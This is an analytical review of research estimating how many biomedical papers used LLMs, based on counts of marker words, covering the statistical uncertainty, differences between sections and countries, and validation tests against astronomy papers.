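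Lee estimated the size of such errors by extrapolating between years before ChatGPT, when any excess must be an error. The errors grew the further ahead the extrapolation went. For single style words, they were at most 1.4 percentage points one year ahead and as much as 5.5 points three years ahead. For sets of words, which are closer to what the biomedical estimate uses, the error three years ahead was between 0.6 and 2.2 points.

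The gap from 2022 to 2025 is also three years. An error of 2 points would move the country-comparison estimate for 2025 by about 4 points, and all of Lee's three-year errors for sets would overstate LLM use. But Lee fitted those lines to only two or three years of data, and the errors were generally smaller with more years, so a line fitted to five years should be more accurate. The comparison is only a rough guide, because Korean abstracts are very different from full papers in English.

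### What the standard errors cover

The preprint's standard errors combine the small chance variation in the counts with the uncertainty of the extrapolated line. To estimate that uncertainty, Holzwarth and colleagues measure how far the points from 2018 to 2022 scatter around the line and use this to work out how far a later point could fall from it by chance.

For December 2025, about four-fifths of the variance in p_human comes from month-to-month scatter, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the trend line's height and slope. Sixty months of data are enough to determine the line well if the trend is straight and one month's deviation doesn't carry over into the next.

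The yearly figures are less certain than they look. A line fitted to five points leaves only three degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter, so a 95% interval should extend about 3.2 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 2. For the 2025 estimate of 77%, this widens the interval from 73%–81% to roughly 71%–83%.

The last step is to combine the two sources into an error for β. Holzwarth and colleagues use the delta method, a standard approximation that multiplies the variance of each input by the square of the result's sensitivity to it. For this estimator, it gives:

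Var(β) = Var(q) / (1 − p_human)² + (1 − q)² × Var(p_human) / (1 − p_human)⁴

The formula printed in the preprint omits the squares, which makes its second term negative. As a result, a less certain line would make the estimate look more certain.

This is probably a misprint that didn't affect the results. For full papers in an average-sized month with an estimate of 89%, the printed formula gives a standard error of at most about 0.3 percentage points, but the preprint reports 3 points for December. The correct formula, with the squares, gives an error for 2023 about two and a half times the error for 2025, which is consistent with the reported values of 0.05 and 0.02.

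Even with the right formula, the standard error does not show whether a straight line is the right model. Saad and Ting write that the estimator is unbiased only if the linear extension is correct, and that the preprint reports no uncertainty on the extension. The second point is too strong, since the standard errors do include the uncertainty of the fitted line. But their calculation assumes that the trend from 2018 to 2022 would have continued unchanged to the end of 2025.

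In their own study of astronomy papers, which uses a different model, Saad and Ting tried three assumptions about how the use of marker words would have changed after 2020 without LLMs. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line gave an LLM share of 54% for 2025, with a statistical uncertainty of 8 points either way. Holding the words' frequency at its 2020 level gave about 80%. Assuming that the words drifted as neutral astronomy words did gave a share in between. The choice of assumption changed the estimate by up to 26 points, far more than the statistical error.

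The biomedical estimate seems to depend less on this choice. With the 251-word set, the line rises only from about 83% in 2022 to 84% in 2025, and holding it at 83% would raise the estimate from 69% to 71%. The estimate would change more only if, after 2022, marker words had spread faster than before or become less common among people who don't use LLMs.

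## Which parts of a paper show the most traces

Discussion sections show the most LLM use, and Methods sections show the least. Holzwarth and colleagues ran their estimator separately on the abstract, each of the four standard sections and the full paper. They repeated the analysis on crops, which are random 255-word stretches of text, to compare the sections at equal length. The table gives the estimated share of papers published in December 2025 with LLM use, by the text analyzed.

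| Part of the paper | Median length in words | Whole text | 255-word crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 248 | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 595 | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 1,270 | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 1,852 | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 1,179 | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 5,156 | 89% | 40% |

The five parts rank in the same order in both columns, but cropping widens the gap between Discussion and Methods from 24 to 36 percentage points. Cropping also lowers the full paper's figure from the highest in the table to the second lowest.

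Language model use has spread so quickly that even the Methods estimate for December 2025 (54%) is slightly above the 2024 estimate for full papers (52%).

### Comparing sections at equal length

Whole sections are hard to compare because a typical Results section is more than seven times as long as a typical abstract. Authors have more places to use an LLM in a longer text, and a single edited paragraph can be enough for the whole section to count as LLM-edited. LLM use in a longer text is also more likely to leave a marker word, so the estimator misses less of it.

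Holzwarth and colleagues therefore took one 255-word crop from a random place in each section. They chose that length because it was the median for abstracts in the data they first explored. The median in the final dataset is 248 words, so more than half of the abstracts are shorter than a crop. The team used those whole, which is why the abstract figure hardly changes. A crop covers a little over two-fifths of a typical Introduction, about a fifth of a typical Discussion or Methods section, and a seventh of a typical Results section.

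The figure is higher for Discussions (78%) than for Methods (54%), and length doesn't explain the difference, because the two sections had similar median lengths even before cropping. Results sections are the longest, yet they have the second-lowest figure.

### Why full papers reach 89% and their crops only 40%

A paper counts towards the 89% if any part of it shows traces of LLM use. If one researcher uses an LLM only on the Introduction of a paper, and another uses one only on the Discussion of a different paper, each section's figure includes one of the papers, but the full-paper figure includes both. The full-paper figure should therefore be at least as high as the highest section figure, 78%.

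The full-paper estimate of 89% is higher than the estimate for any single section because the traces aren't always in the same papers. If every author who used an LLM used it on the Discussion, the full-paper figure would be 78%, the same as the figure for the Discussion. If using an LLM on one section had nothing to do with using it on another, the figures for the four main sections would imply that more than 98% of papers had a trace somewhere (1 − 0.37 × 0.46 × 0.42 × 0.22). The estimate falls between these figures because authors who use an LLM on one section are more likely to use it on the others, but many don't use it throughout.

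Dividing each section's figure by 89% gives a rough idea of what LLM-assisted papers look like. About 88% of them would have an LLM-assisted Discussion, 76% an assisted abstract, 71% an assisted Introduction, 65% assisted Results and 61% assisted Methods. (These percentages are not in the preprint, and they take each estimate at face value.)

Testing a random crop of the full paper measures how likely a stretch of its text is to show LLM use, so an edited paragraph outside the crop does not count. Methods and Results make up about 60% of the words in a typical paper, so most crops come from these two sections, which show the fewest traces.

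That accounts for only part of the drop to 40%. Averaging the crop figures for the five parts, weighted by their median lengths, gives about 50%. The remaining difference probably comes from the estimator. It uses a single set of marker words for every kind of prose in the full-paper crops, and no set can suit them all equally well. Mixing the sections also gives more weight to those that would have contained few markers without LLMs, for the same reason that pooling countries does. If those are mainly Methods and Results, this lowers the estimate. The 40% is therefore probably too low, and around half of all 255-word stretches is more plausible.

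A study of astronomy papers shows how much the estimate for full papers depends on counting a trace anywhere in the text. Saad and Ting judge each paper by how often marker words occur across its main text, so one edited section in a long paper carries less weight. This gives an estimate of 54% for 2025. For the abstracts of the same papers, they give 75% in one passage and 61% in another. Both figures are higher than the main-text estimate, whereas in the biomedical study the estimate for full papers is much higher than the one for abstracts. However, the uncertainty for the astronomy abstracts is large (16 percentage points either way on the 75%).

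### What the Methods figures imply about patchy use

The estimate of LLM use in Methods is 54% from whole sections but 32% from 255-word crops, so only about 59% of the crops from LLM-assisted Methods sections show a trace. For Discussions, 87% do, even though a crop covers about the same fraction of both sections. The two Methods estimates would match if every author who used an LLM on the Methods ran the whole section through it and any 255 words of the result contained a marker word.

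The simplest explanation is that authors use LLMs on some paragraphs of the Methods and not on others. An author might ask an LLM to help describe the study design, then copy the laboratory protocol from the group's previous paper.

Other evidence also suggests that LLM use within papers is patchy. In *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, Richard She ran a detector, software that judges whether an LLM wrote a text, on papers from 13 biomedical journals. It scores overlapping passages of several hundred words, so it can find a single LLM-written passage in a longer paper. In 2025, 12.4% of papers had at least one flagged passage, and most of those had only a few, surrounded by text the detector judged to be human. Flagged text was very rare in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where it was almost always in the closing remarks of the Discussion or in a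 section on the study's limitations. Richard She left out the Methods, so these results don't show how patchy LLM use is in that section.

*How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* reports that the share of PMC articles using the marker word "underscore" six or more times in the main text, excluding the abstract, rose more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. Editing a single paragraph with a language model would not easily explain six uses of a fairly rare verb.

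But the 54% and 32% could also arise if authors who used LLMs on their Methods used them throughout the section. Methods sentences are full of doses, reagents, machine names and software versions, which leave little room for "crucial" or "underscores". An LLM could thoroughly revise 255 words of such text without adding a marker. If that happened in 41% of crops from LLM-assisted sections, and each stretch of a section were independent of the next, it would happen in only about 1% of sections five times as long (0.41 to the fifth power). The estimator would then detect nearly all the LLM-assisted Methods sections from the full text, but miss 41% of them from a crop.

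Both explanations are probably partly right, but the data don't show how much each contributes. This affects how to read one of the preprint's main findings, that authors are twice as likely to use an LLM for a paragraph of the Discussion (68%) as for a paragraph of the Methods (32%). The comparison is fair only if crops miss LLM use about equally often in both sections. If they miss more of it in Methods, the real difference is smaller.

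### How other methods rank the sections

Studies that don't rely on a list of marker words mostly rank the parts of a paper in the same order. Liang and colleagues estimated the share of sentences that an LLM had substantially modified. To learn what such text looks like, they had an LLM reduce human-written paragraphs to outlines and then write new paragraphs from the outlines. Their estimates for September 2024 cover abstracts and introductions.

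| Papers | Abstracts | Introductions |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 22.5% | 19.6% |
| Electrical engineering and systems science | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| Nature portfolio journals | 8.9% | 9.4% |

These figures are much lower than those for biomedical papers, partly because they are shares of sentences rather than papers, and partly because the method largely misses light editing. When the team had an LLM proofread abstracts, the estimate rose by only about one percentage point. The method also gave estimates of 2.4% to 3.4% for November 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so a few points of each figure are probably error.

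Abstracts show clearly more traces of language models than introductions only in computer science and mathematics. In the Nature journals, which are the closest to biomedicine, introductions show slightly more, but the confidence intervals overlap. The 8-point lead of abstracts in the biomedical crops therefore does not hold across fields.

The low figures for methods are more consistent. In computer science papers, Liang and colleagues found more LLM-modified text in abstracts, introductions, related-work sections and conclusions than in methods and experiments, and results for electrical engineering papers were similar. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the same work, reports that abstracts had the highest share in both fields and experiment sections had the lowest. These figures are shares of sentences, so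 a section's length alone doesn't raise its figure.

Sections also differed widely in *AI-Assisted Writing is Growing Fastest among Less Established Scientists*, the study whose data are most similar to those behind the 89% estimate. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) applied the sentence-based method to about two million PMC papers accepted between 2021 and 2024. They found that LLM-generated text increased much more in the Introduction and Discussion than in the Methods and Results.

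However, Liu and colleagues took their word frequencies for human and LLM text from the earlier team's work on bioRxiv preprints. That team had analysed only the preprints' abstracts, so the frequencies presumably reflect the way abstracts are written. They may fit an Introduction or Discussion fairly well but a Methods section less well, which could account for some of the difference.

A detector avoids this problem because it doesn't use a fixed table of word frequencies. Evanko and Di Natale ran one on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). In 2024 it flagged 23% of 11,959 abstracts and 10% of 11,875 methods sections. The ratio of 2.3 is close to the 2.1 in the biomedical crops (67% and 32%).

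Evanko and Di Natale had previously noticed that methods text can produce false alarms, which would make the real difference larger. But false alarms were rare in this study. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detector wrongly flagged 13 of 18,303 methods sections and 40 of 18,467 abstracts. Scoring could have mattered more, because the detector classified each text by its average score. It could therefore miss one LLM-written paragraph in a long methods section, while the same paragraph would make up most of an abstract. Some of the 13-point difference may reflect LLM use in only parts of the methods sections.

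*Prevalence of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Text in Neurosurgical Publications*, a much smaller study, divided 100 papers into 2,452 segments of about 200 words, which are even in length like the crops. Its detector flagged 8.2% of the abstract segments. Methods came second with 2.1%, ahead of the Discussion, unlike in the larger studies. But the Methods figure comes from only nine flagged segments, and the Introduction, Results and Discussion had 18 in total, so a few false alarms could change the order of every section except the abstract.

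### Why Discussions and abstracts lead

The studies don't show why authors would use LLMs more in some sections than in others, though two teams offer untested explanations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Introduction and Discussion involve more persuasion and interpretation. Authors have to explain why a study was needed and what its findings mean, whereas procedures and data largely determine what goes into the Methods and Results. Liang and colleagues point out that LLMs are good at summarising, which may encourage people to use them for abstracts. This would also fit conclusions, but it doesn't explain the high figures for introductions.

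Methods sections may also show fewer traces because laboratories often reuse descriptions of their standard procedures, which leaves less new text for an LLM to write or correct. The Discussion has to be new for each paper, and it is probably the hardest section to write in a second language. These are plausible guesses, and testing them would require drafts or chat logs, or at least a survey that asked about each section separately.

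The list of marker words may also work better on some sections than on others, because it was compiled from abstracts and contains words that LLMs overuse there. If LLMs overuse different words when they describe an experiment, the list will include them only if they are also common enough in abstracts. Many biomedical abstracts contain a few sentences on methods, so the list should have some of these words, but it probably works less well on a Methods section than on an abstract.

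The strongest evidence against a large difference between sections comes from astronomy. Saad and Ting found that the number of marker words per thousand words of text was 2.6 times as high by 2025 as in 2015–2019, and that it had risen by a similar factor in the introduction, methods, results, discussion and conclusions. If LLM-assisted text contained three times as many markers as other text, using an LLM on 68% of the text would raise the rate by a factor of about 2.4, and using it on 32% would raise it by a factor of about 1.6. Similar factors suggest similar use in every section. Astronomers may work differently from biomedical researchers, though, and Saad and Ting didn't estimate how much LLMs were used in each section.

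Even if marker words rise by the same factor in two sections, the biomedical method could still give very different estimates for them. Suppose, as an invented example, that authors use an LLM on 70% of both Discussions and Methods sections, always on the whole section, and that this triples the number of marker words. Unassisted Discussions contain an average of 1.5 markers per 255 words, and unassisted Methods contain 0.35. If the markers are distributed at random, the estimator gives 67% for Discussion crops and 35% for Methods crops. These are almost the same as the real figures, even though LLM use in the example is equal in both sections.

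The example doesn't fit the results for whole sections, however. A typical Methods section is five times as long as a crop, long enough for the missing markers to appear, so the estimator would give 68%. The actual figure is 54%, compared with 78% for Discussions of about the same length. A shortage of marker words could therefore explain much of the difference between the crops, but is less likely to explain the difference between the whole sections. Authors probably do use LLMs less on their Methods than on their Discussions, though by less than the twofold difference between the crops suggests.

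## Differences between countries and the role of English

Estimated LLM use varies more between countries than between the sections of a paper. For papers published in 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues estimate LLM use at 85% in South Korea and 28% in the UK. They compared the 20 countries with the most papers, assigning each paper to the country of its first author's first affiliation. Figures in the table are percentages, except the standard errors, which are in percentage points. The second and third columns give the share of papers with at least one marker word.

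| Country | Marker words, 2022 | Marker words, 2025 | Estimated LLM use, 2025 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 72 | 96 | 85 | 2 |
| China | 75 | 97 | 82 | 2 |
| Taiwan | 77 | 96 | 80 | 4 |
| Iran | 68 | 94 | 78 | 3 |
| Spain | 86 | 97 | 70 | 7 |
| India | 86 | 96 | 69 | 5 |
| Switzerland | 90 | 97 | 67 | 7 |
| Turkey | 64 | 90 | 67 | 5 |
| Brazil | 82 | 94 | 63 | 4 |
| Italy | 85 | 95 | 61 | 5 |
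| Japan | 68 | 86 | 55 | 4 |
| Germany | 90 | 96 | 53 | 4 |
| Netherlands | 86 | 95 | 49 | 5 |
| Poland | 83 | 94 | 48 | 8 |
| Sweden | 87 | 93 | 47 | 11 |
| Canada | 92 | 96 | 46 | 14 |
| USA | 93 | 97 | 39 | 5 |
| France | 88 | 93 | 33 | 11 |
| Australia | 91 | 95 | 31 | 11 |
| UK | 91 | 95 | 28 | 7 |
| All native-English countries | 92 | 96 | 37 | 3 |
| All other countries | 79 | 95 | 72 | 2 |
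| Whole corpus | 83 | 95 | 68 | 2 |

The native-English countries are Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa, the UK and the US. South Africa is an odd choice, since most South Africans have another first language, but it has too few papers to affect the group much.

The grouping is based on where people work, not on their native language. A paper whose first author is a Chinese postdoc at a Boston hospital counts as American, and one whose first author works in Shanghai counts as Chinese even if an American colleague rewrote every paragraph. This mixing probably makes the two groups look more alike than native and non-native English writers are.

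The country comparison uses the smaller set of 251 marker words, which misses more LLM-assisted papers, so its estimate for the whole corpus is 68% rather than 77%. The team warns that some country figures may be too low for the same reason. A country's figure should therefore be compared with 68%, not with 77% or 89%.

### How precise the country estimates are

The standard errors range from 2 to 14 percentage points. Because each line is fitted to only five yearly points, a 95% interval extends about 3.2 standard errors to each side. The intervals are roughly 79% to 91% for South Korea, 23% to 55% for the US and 6% to 50% for the UK. Canada's extends from almost zero to about 90%, and those for France and Australia include zero.

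These figures don't show whether British researchers use LLMs less than Australian, French or American ones, so the UK's last place means little. But the difference between the UK and South Korea is far too large to be chance, as is the difference between the two groups, whose intervals are about 27% to 47% and 66% to 78%.

English ability doesn't explain the whole ranking. Holzwarth and colleagues use the 2022 frequency of marker words as a rough measure of how well a country's researchers write English, because the markers include fairly uncommon words such as "exacerbating" and "invaluable". Countries with lower frequencies in 2022 generally have higher estimates for 2025. But Turkey and Japan, which had two of the lowest frequencies, have estimates well below South Korea's.

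Japan's estimate may simply be too low. The method assumes that every LLM-assisted paper contains a marker word, which is easier to believe in South Korea, where 96% of all papers contained one in 2025, than in Japan, where 86% did. If 5% of Japan's LLM-assisted papers had no marker, its estimate would be about 66% instead of 55%, and if 10% had none, it would be about 81%. (This calculation and the others below that use the table are not in the preprint and rely on its rounded figures.)

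### How the vocabulary converged

In 2022, 92% of papers from countries where English is the native language contained a marker word, compared with 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. China's share rose from 75% in 2022 to 97% in 2025, when it equaled the US share.

Some narrowing was inevitable, because neither group's share can exceed 100%. The share of papers without a marker word is a better test. In 2022, such papers were about 2.6 times as common in other countries as in native-English ones (21% against 8%). In 2025 they were only about 1.25 times as common (5% against 4%), so the 100% limit alone doesn't explain the narrowing.

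If the extrapolated lines are right, then without LLMs about 94% of papers from native-English countries and 82% of the others would have contained a marker word in 2025. The gap would have shrunk from 13 percentage points to about 12, but it actually shrank to 1.

China is a partial exception. The estimate for China implies an expected frequency of about 83% in 2025, up from 75% in 2022, so these words were already spreading quickly in Chinese papers before ChatGPT. Better English teaching, translation software and paid editing could all have contributed.

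The convergence is in the percentage of papers, which doesn't reflect how many marker words each paper contains. A paper with one "additionally" counts the same as a paper with 40 marker words, so two countries can have equal percentages even if their papers read quite differently.

### Do native speakers use LLMs less, or hide it better?

The obvious explanation for the gap between 37% and 72% is that people who find English harder use LLMs more. According to Wang (王), Kobak called the result unsurprising because non-native speakers often use LLMs to translate text and polish grammar.

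In their earlier study of PubMed abstracts, Kobak and colleagues suggested another possibility, that native English speakers might use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. For example, an American author may change "underscores the pivotal role" in an LLM-revised paragraph back to "shows", while an author who is less sure of what sounds natural in English has less reason to change it.

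Native speakers could also leave fewer traces without trying to, because they may use an LLM on less of their text. An LLM that only shortens two paragraphs of the Discussion has far fewer chances to add a marker than one that translates the whole paper and so chooses nearly every word.

The word counts can't separate these explanations. The estimator measures the share of LLM-assisted papers multiplied by the chance that the LLM adds a marker to a paper that would otherwise have had none. The preprint sets that chance at 100%. If it were about half as high in native-English countries as elsewhere, the estimates could be 37% for native-English countries and 72% for the others even if LLM use were equal in both groups.

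If the true share is 72% in both groups, about 3 in every 100 LLM-assisted papers from native-English countries, rather than zero, would have to be free of marker words. Even without an LLM, only about 6 in 100 papers would be free of them. Light editing or careful rereading could easily account for such a small difference.

### Why the method works badly for native-English countries

The same shortage of marker-free papers makes these estimates very sensitive to the extrapolated line. In native-English countries, 4% of papers had no marker word in 2025. If the line predicts that 7% would have had none, the estimated share is 43%. A prediction of 6% gives 33%, and 5% gives 20%. An error of one percentage point in the line therefore moves the result by roughly ten points. In the other countries, where the line predicts about 18%, the same error moves the result by about a point and a half,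 and in South Korea by about half a point.

The estimates also assume that, without language models, the use of marker words in each country would have continued along a straight line. Assuming no rise after 2022 would increase the estimate for native-English countries from 37% to around 50%, but the estimate for the other countries only from 72% to about 76%. The difference for native-English countries comes from an expected rise of less than two points, which nobody can observe.

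### What other methods find

Estimates without this weakness also show more traces of LLMs in papers from countries where English is not the main language. For abstracts published in 2024, Kobak and colleagues measured a frequency gap of about 5 points in the UK and Australia and about 20 points in China, South Korea and Taiwan. This gap changes by only one point for each point of error in the line, but native speakers who delete marker words would also lower it.

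Evanko and Di Natale used a detector, which is harder to mislead by deleting a few words, to analyze manuscripts submitted to American cancer journals. They found that authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI. The detector raised far too few false alarms on abstracts from before ChatGPT to explain this difference, even though detectors have a reputation for mistaking non-native English for machine text. Native speakers may rewrite AI text more heavily, which could account for part of the difference, since thoroughly reworked text may no longer look machine-written.

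Liu and colleagues found a much smaller difference in papers from the archive used for the 89% estimate. Between 2021 and 2024, the estimated share of AI-generated sentences in Introductions and Discussions rose from 4% to 20% in non-English-speaking countries and from 6% to 17% in English-speaking ones. They describe this as growth of about 400% and 183%, which exaggerates the difference because ChatGPT was not available in 2021 and the starting values are essentially measurement error. The increases to compare are 16 and 11 percentage points.

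The grouping of countries may understate the difference, because it counts a country as English-speaking if at least 20% of its people speak English. The differences are larger within the non-English-speaking group. The share rose from 5% to 8% in the Netherlands, which ranks first in the world on an index of adult English skills, and from 4% to 14% in China, which ranks 91st. Across all countries, the correlation between English skills and the increase was −0.65.

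This evidence makes it likely that researchers who find English harder use LLMs more. The twofold difference in the preprint is less certain. Liu and colleagues' figures suggest a smaller one, and the word counts are also consistent with equal use in the two groups, though that is unlikely.

### Institutions, careers and publishers

Language is correlated with other differences between researchers. Siler's *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026) counts marker words in 7.3 million articles from four publishers and identifies economic development and closeness to English as key predictors of regional differences in LLM-associated language. Siler also found more of this language at lower-ranked institutions than at elite universities, and more at young for-profit publishers than at their competitors. He describes adoption as "pervasive but socially stratified".

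Where researchers publish could explain part of the differences between countries. In the PubMed study, the frequency gap for 2024 was 21 points for the publisher MDPI and 20 points for Frontiers, but only 7 points for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together. It was 34 points for South Korean papers in the MDPI journal *Sensors*. Journals with quick review also publish more recently written papers, so while LLM use is growing, countries that publish in them often would have higher figures. Holzwarth and colleagues don't adjust their country estimates for where papers were published.

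Liu and colleagues compare papers within the same journal and subfield. Averaged over 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-generated sentences still rose by 2 percentage points more in papers from non-English-speaking countries, so the choice of journal doesn't explain the whole gap.

An institution's rank can matter about as much as its country's language. Papers from universities outside the top 100 showed larger increases than papers from the top 100, in both English-speaking and other countries. The increase at lower-ranked institutions in English-speaking countries was about the same as at top-ranked institutions elsewhere. Well-funded universities often have professional editors and writing courses, which could reduce the need for an LLM.

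Seniority matters mainly for the corresponding author, who usually oversees the project. Papers with a junior corresponding author showed larger increases than papers with a senior one. First authors usually write the draft, and in non-English-speaking countries the increases for junior and senior first authors differed by only 0.2 percentage points. Established scientists there seem to need help with English almost as much as beginners do.

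### LLMs as a language aid

If LLMs help people write English, papers by non-native speakers should become more like papers by native speakers. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI as a Linguistic Equalizer in Global Science*, tested this on 5.65 million articles from 2021 to 2024. They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, to measure how closely each text resembled papers by authors in the US.

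Articles from non-English-speaking countries that contained LLM marker words moved closer to the American style than articles without them, by 0.15% in 2023 and 0.4% in 2024. The shifts were tiny, partly because the texts were already very similar, but the differences between groups are more persuasive than the size. The shift was largest for teams working within one country whose language is far from English, and smaller for international teams that included someone from an English-speaking country. It was also smaller in high-impact journals, where authors may already have had professional editing.

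Filimonovic and colleagues identify LLM use from the wording of titles and abstracts and then measure a change in wording, which weakens the test. They got similar results when they removed LLM-marked papers from the American comparison set, so the two groups' adoption of the same marker words doesn't fully explain why they became more alike. Greater similarity to American papers doesn't show that the writing is clearer or better.

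LLMs may also help researchers finish more papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, 2025) followed authors on three preprint servers from January 2018 to June 2024. They assumed each author adopted LLMs with their first abstract that looked LLM-assisted, then compared the author's later output with that of similar researchers with no such abstracts.

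Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% on the social science server SSRN. Researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions had gains of 43% on arXiv and 89% on both bioRxiv and SSRN. Gains for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries ranged from 24% on arXiv to 46% on SSRN.

Names are a crude guide to first language, so a better comparison is between researchers with Asian names in Asia and those with Asian names in the US, the UK, Canada or Australia, who probably write English more easily on average. The group in Asia gained significantly more only on bioRxiv. That is the server closest to biomedicine, but the language explanation would be stronger if the difference had appeared on all three servers.

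LLMs may not have caused the gains. An author who is starting a productive year posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to flag one as LLM-written. The increase in output then looks like an effect of adopting LLMs. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not treat their estimates as causal.

Liu and colleagues found only a modest link between AI use and output in biomedicine. Among researchers whose papers showed little increase in AI-generated text, those in English-speaking countries published clearly more papers than those elsewhere. The gap narrowed as AI use grew and was no longer statistically significant among the heaviest users. This is also a correlation, and people who take up a new tool quickly may be unusually ambitious.

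## Tests of the method and where it can fail

Nobody knows how many biomedical papers involved an LLM, so nobody can check the 89% directly, but researchers can test the estimator on texts where they know the answer. It works on simulated texts and does fairly well on Korean abstracts from before ChatGPT, but it fails badly on full astronomy papers.

### The authors' simulation

Holzwarth and colleagues tested the estimator on 100,000 artificial texts, close to the number of papers in a typical year of their sample. Each text was a record of which of 500 marker words it contained. For each word, they drew a random probability, averaging 4%, that it would appear in a human-written text, and multiplied this by a random factor between 1.5 and 6 to get the probability for an LLM-assisted text. They then generated one collection with no LLM use and another in which a chosen share β was LLM-assisted.

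The estimator recovered β to within 2 percentage points at every tested value between 0 and 100%. The largest frequency gap, which the earlier PubMed figure was based on, gave estimates that were far too low. The formula therefore works as intended, and picking the highest of many bounds adds little error when the data are this clean.

The simulation leaves out the step most likely to go wrong. For real papers, the expected frequency comes from extending a line three years beyond the last usable data. The simulation instead gets it by counting words in the first collection, which follows exactly the same probabilities as the human-written part of the second.

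The simulated words also occur independently of one another, and every text has the same number of chances to contain them, as if all papers were equally long. In the PMC sample, paper length ranges from 2,527 words at the 5th percentile to 10,684 at the 95th.

Every simulated LLM-assisted text also gets the full increase in marker words, so none of them has had only a light edit. Suppose human-written texts contain an average of two words from a certain set. About 14% of them would contain none. LLM-assisted texts would contain an average of 7.5, and only about 0.06% would contain none, so the assumption that every assisted text has a marker is almost exactly true. If light editing raised the average only from 2 to 3, about 5% of assisted texts would contain none, and this set would give an estimate of 32% when the true share was 50%. (These examples are not in the preprint.)

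### Tests on years before ChatGPT

A harder test is to fit the line to early years, run the estimator on real data from a later year before ChatGPT, and check whether the estimate is zero.

Lee ran this test on Korean abstracts, using ten combinations of years and looking one to three years ahead. Lee's usual rule accepts a marker word only if its use rises clearly above the trend. No word qualified in nine of the ten runs, and the tenth gave an estimate of 0.6%. The nine runs couldn't test the estimator because they had no words to count, so Lee loosened the rule to admit any style word that had become more common. The ten results then ranged from −1.4% to 7.1%.

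The estimator can therefore give a figure of a few percent when there is no LLM use, but in these abstracts it never came close to 50%. One of the ten runs projected three years ahead, the distance from 2022 to 2025. Its estimate of 0.7% is reassuring, but it is only one result.

Two other studies tested trends from before ChatGPT without using this estimator. Geng and colleagues fitted straight lines to word frequencies in arXiv abstracts up to 2021 and found that the lines predicted the first ten months of 2022 reasonably well. They judged the predictions from graphs of selected words, and ten months is much less than three years.

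*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) measured the rise of em dashes in preprints on the medical server medRxiv. With a false starting date before LLMs arrived, the change was 0.13 percentage points (95% interval −0.33 to 0.58). Em dashes also stayed almost absent from data availability statements, which few authors would ask an LLM to polish. At least one feature of medical writing was therefore stable before ChatGPT, but this is only weak evidence that the 379 words were stable too.

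### An astronomy model that takes length into account

The most thorough challenge comes from Saad and Ting, astronomers at Ohio State University, who analysed 207,111 astronomy papers first posted on arXiv between January 2015 and June 2026. Their model avoids three simplifications in the biomedical method, which records only whether a paper contains a marker, uses one expected frequency for all papers in a given year, and doesn't account for LLM text becoming harder to recognise over time.

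The model counts how often 38 marker words occur in the main text of each paper. For a paper written without an LLM, the expected count is the paper's length multiplied by a background rate, which differs between subfields and drifts over the years. For an LLM-assisted paper, the expected count is higher by an excess factor. Saad and Ting use Bayesian statistics, which combine prior assumptions with the data, to find the share of assisted papers and the excess factor that best fit all the counts.

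Word counts alone can't determine both how many papers were assisted and how many marker words assistance adds to each. A moderate rise in markers could come from many papers with a few extra markers or from a few papers with many. To distinguish these cases, Saad and Ting use 392 papers whose authors disclose using an LLM. These papers contain markers 2.6 to 6.8 times as often as papers from before 2020, which gives the model a rough estimate of how often markers appear in assisted text. When Saad and Ting removed this information and replaced the markers with ten neutral words, the model classified 57% of papers as assisted based on words like "galaxy" and "redshift".

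With the disclosures included, the model estimates LLM use at 20% for 2024, 54% for 2025 and 87% for the first half of 2026. The 2025 estimate assumes that the background rate kept rising, and it is up to 26 percentage points higher with the other two baselines. Every version tested gave an estimate of at least 36% for 2025.

The result depends heavily on whether authors who disclose LLM use are typical of those who use LLMs without disclosing it. The 2025 estimate rises by 22 percentage points if disclosing authors use twice as many markers as the others, and falls by 4 points if they use half as many.

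The excess factor fell from 3.5 in early 2023 to 1.5 in 2026, so the traces in each paper became fainter as LLM use spread. But part of this decline comes from the assumed background. In 2026, marker words were about 2.5 times as common across all the papers as before 2020, which would be impossible if assisted papers had only 1.5 times the pre-2020 rate. The background in the model must therefore have risen by roughly 70%, according to a rough calculation from the rounded figures. Papers that disclosed LLM use in 2026 still had about three times as many markers as papers from before 2020.

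The 87% estimate for 2026 is therefore less certain than its interval of 77% to 95% suggests. When assisted text has only 1.5 times as many markers as other text, a small error in the background greatly changes the estimated share. Saad and Ting tested their model on simulated papers with an excess that low, and on average it came within six percentage points of the true share when that share was at least 15%. But they gave the model the true background, so this simulation, like the biomedical one, leaves out the difficult step of estimating it.

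This 87% is close to the biomedical 89% partly by coincidence. The astronomy figure is for papers first posted in early 2026, whereas most of the biomedical papers published in December 2025 were written around the middle of 2025. For 2025 as a whole, the astronomy estimate was 54%. LLM use may also differ between the two fields, and the two estimates define it differently.

### The null test with neutral words

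Saad and Ting also ran the biomedical estimator on their astronomy papers. With the 38 marker words, it gave an LLM share of 47% for 2025. With ten neutral words, including "galaxy", "sample" and "temperature", it gave 51%. LLM use is unlikely to add the word "galaxy" to a paper, so the second estimate should have been close to zero. A set of 15 common hedges and intensifiers, such as "apparent" and "considerable", gave a similar false result.

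Saad and Ting attribute the rise in the neutral words to papers getting longer. The median astronomy paper grew from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025, and a word used at the same rate is more likely to appear at least once in a longer paper. When they counted occurrences per thousand words instead, most of the rise disappeared.

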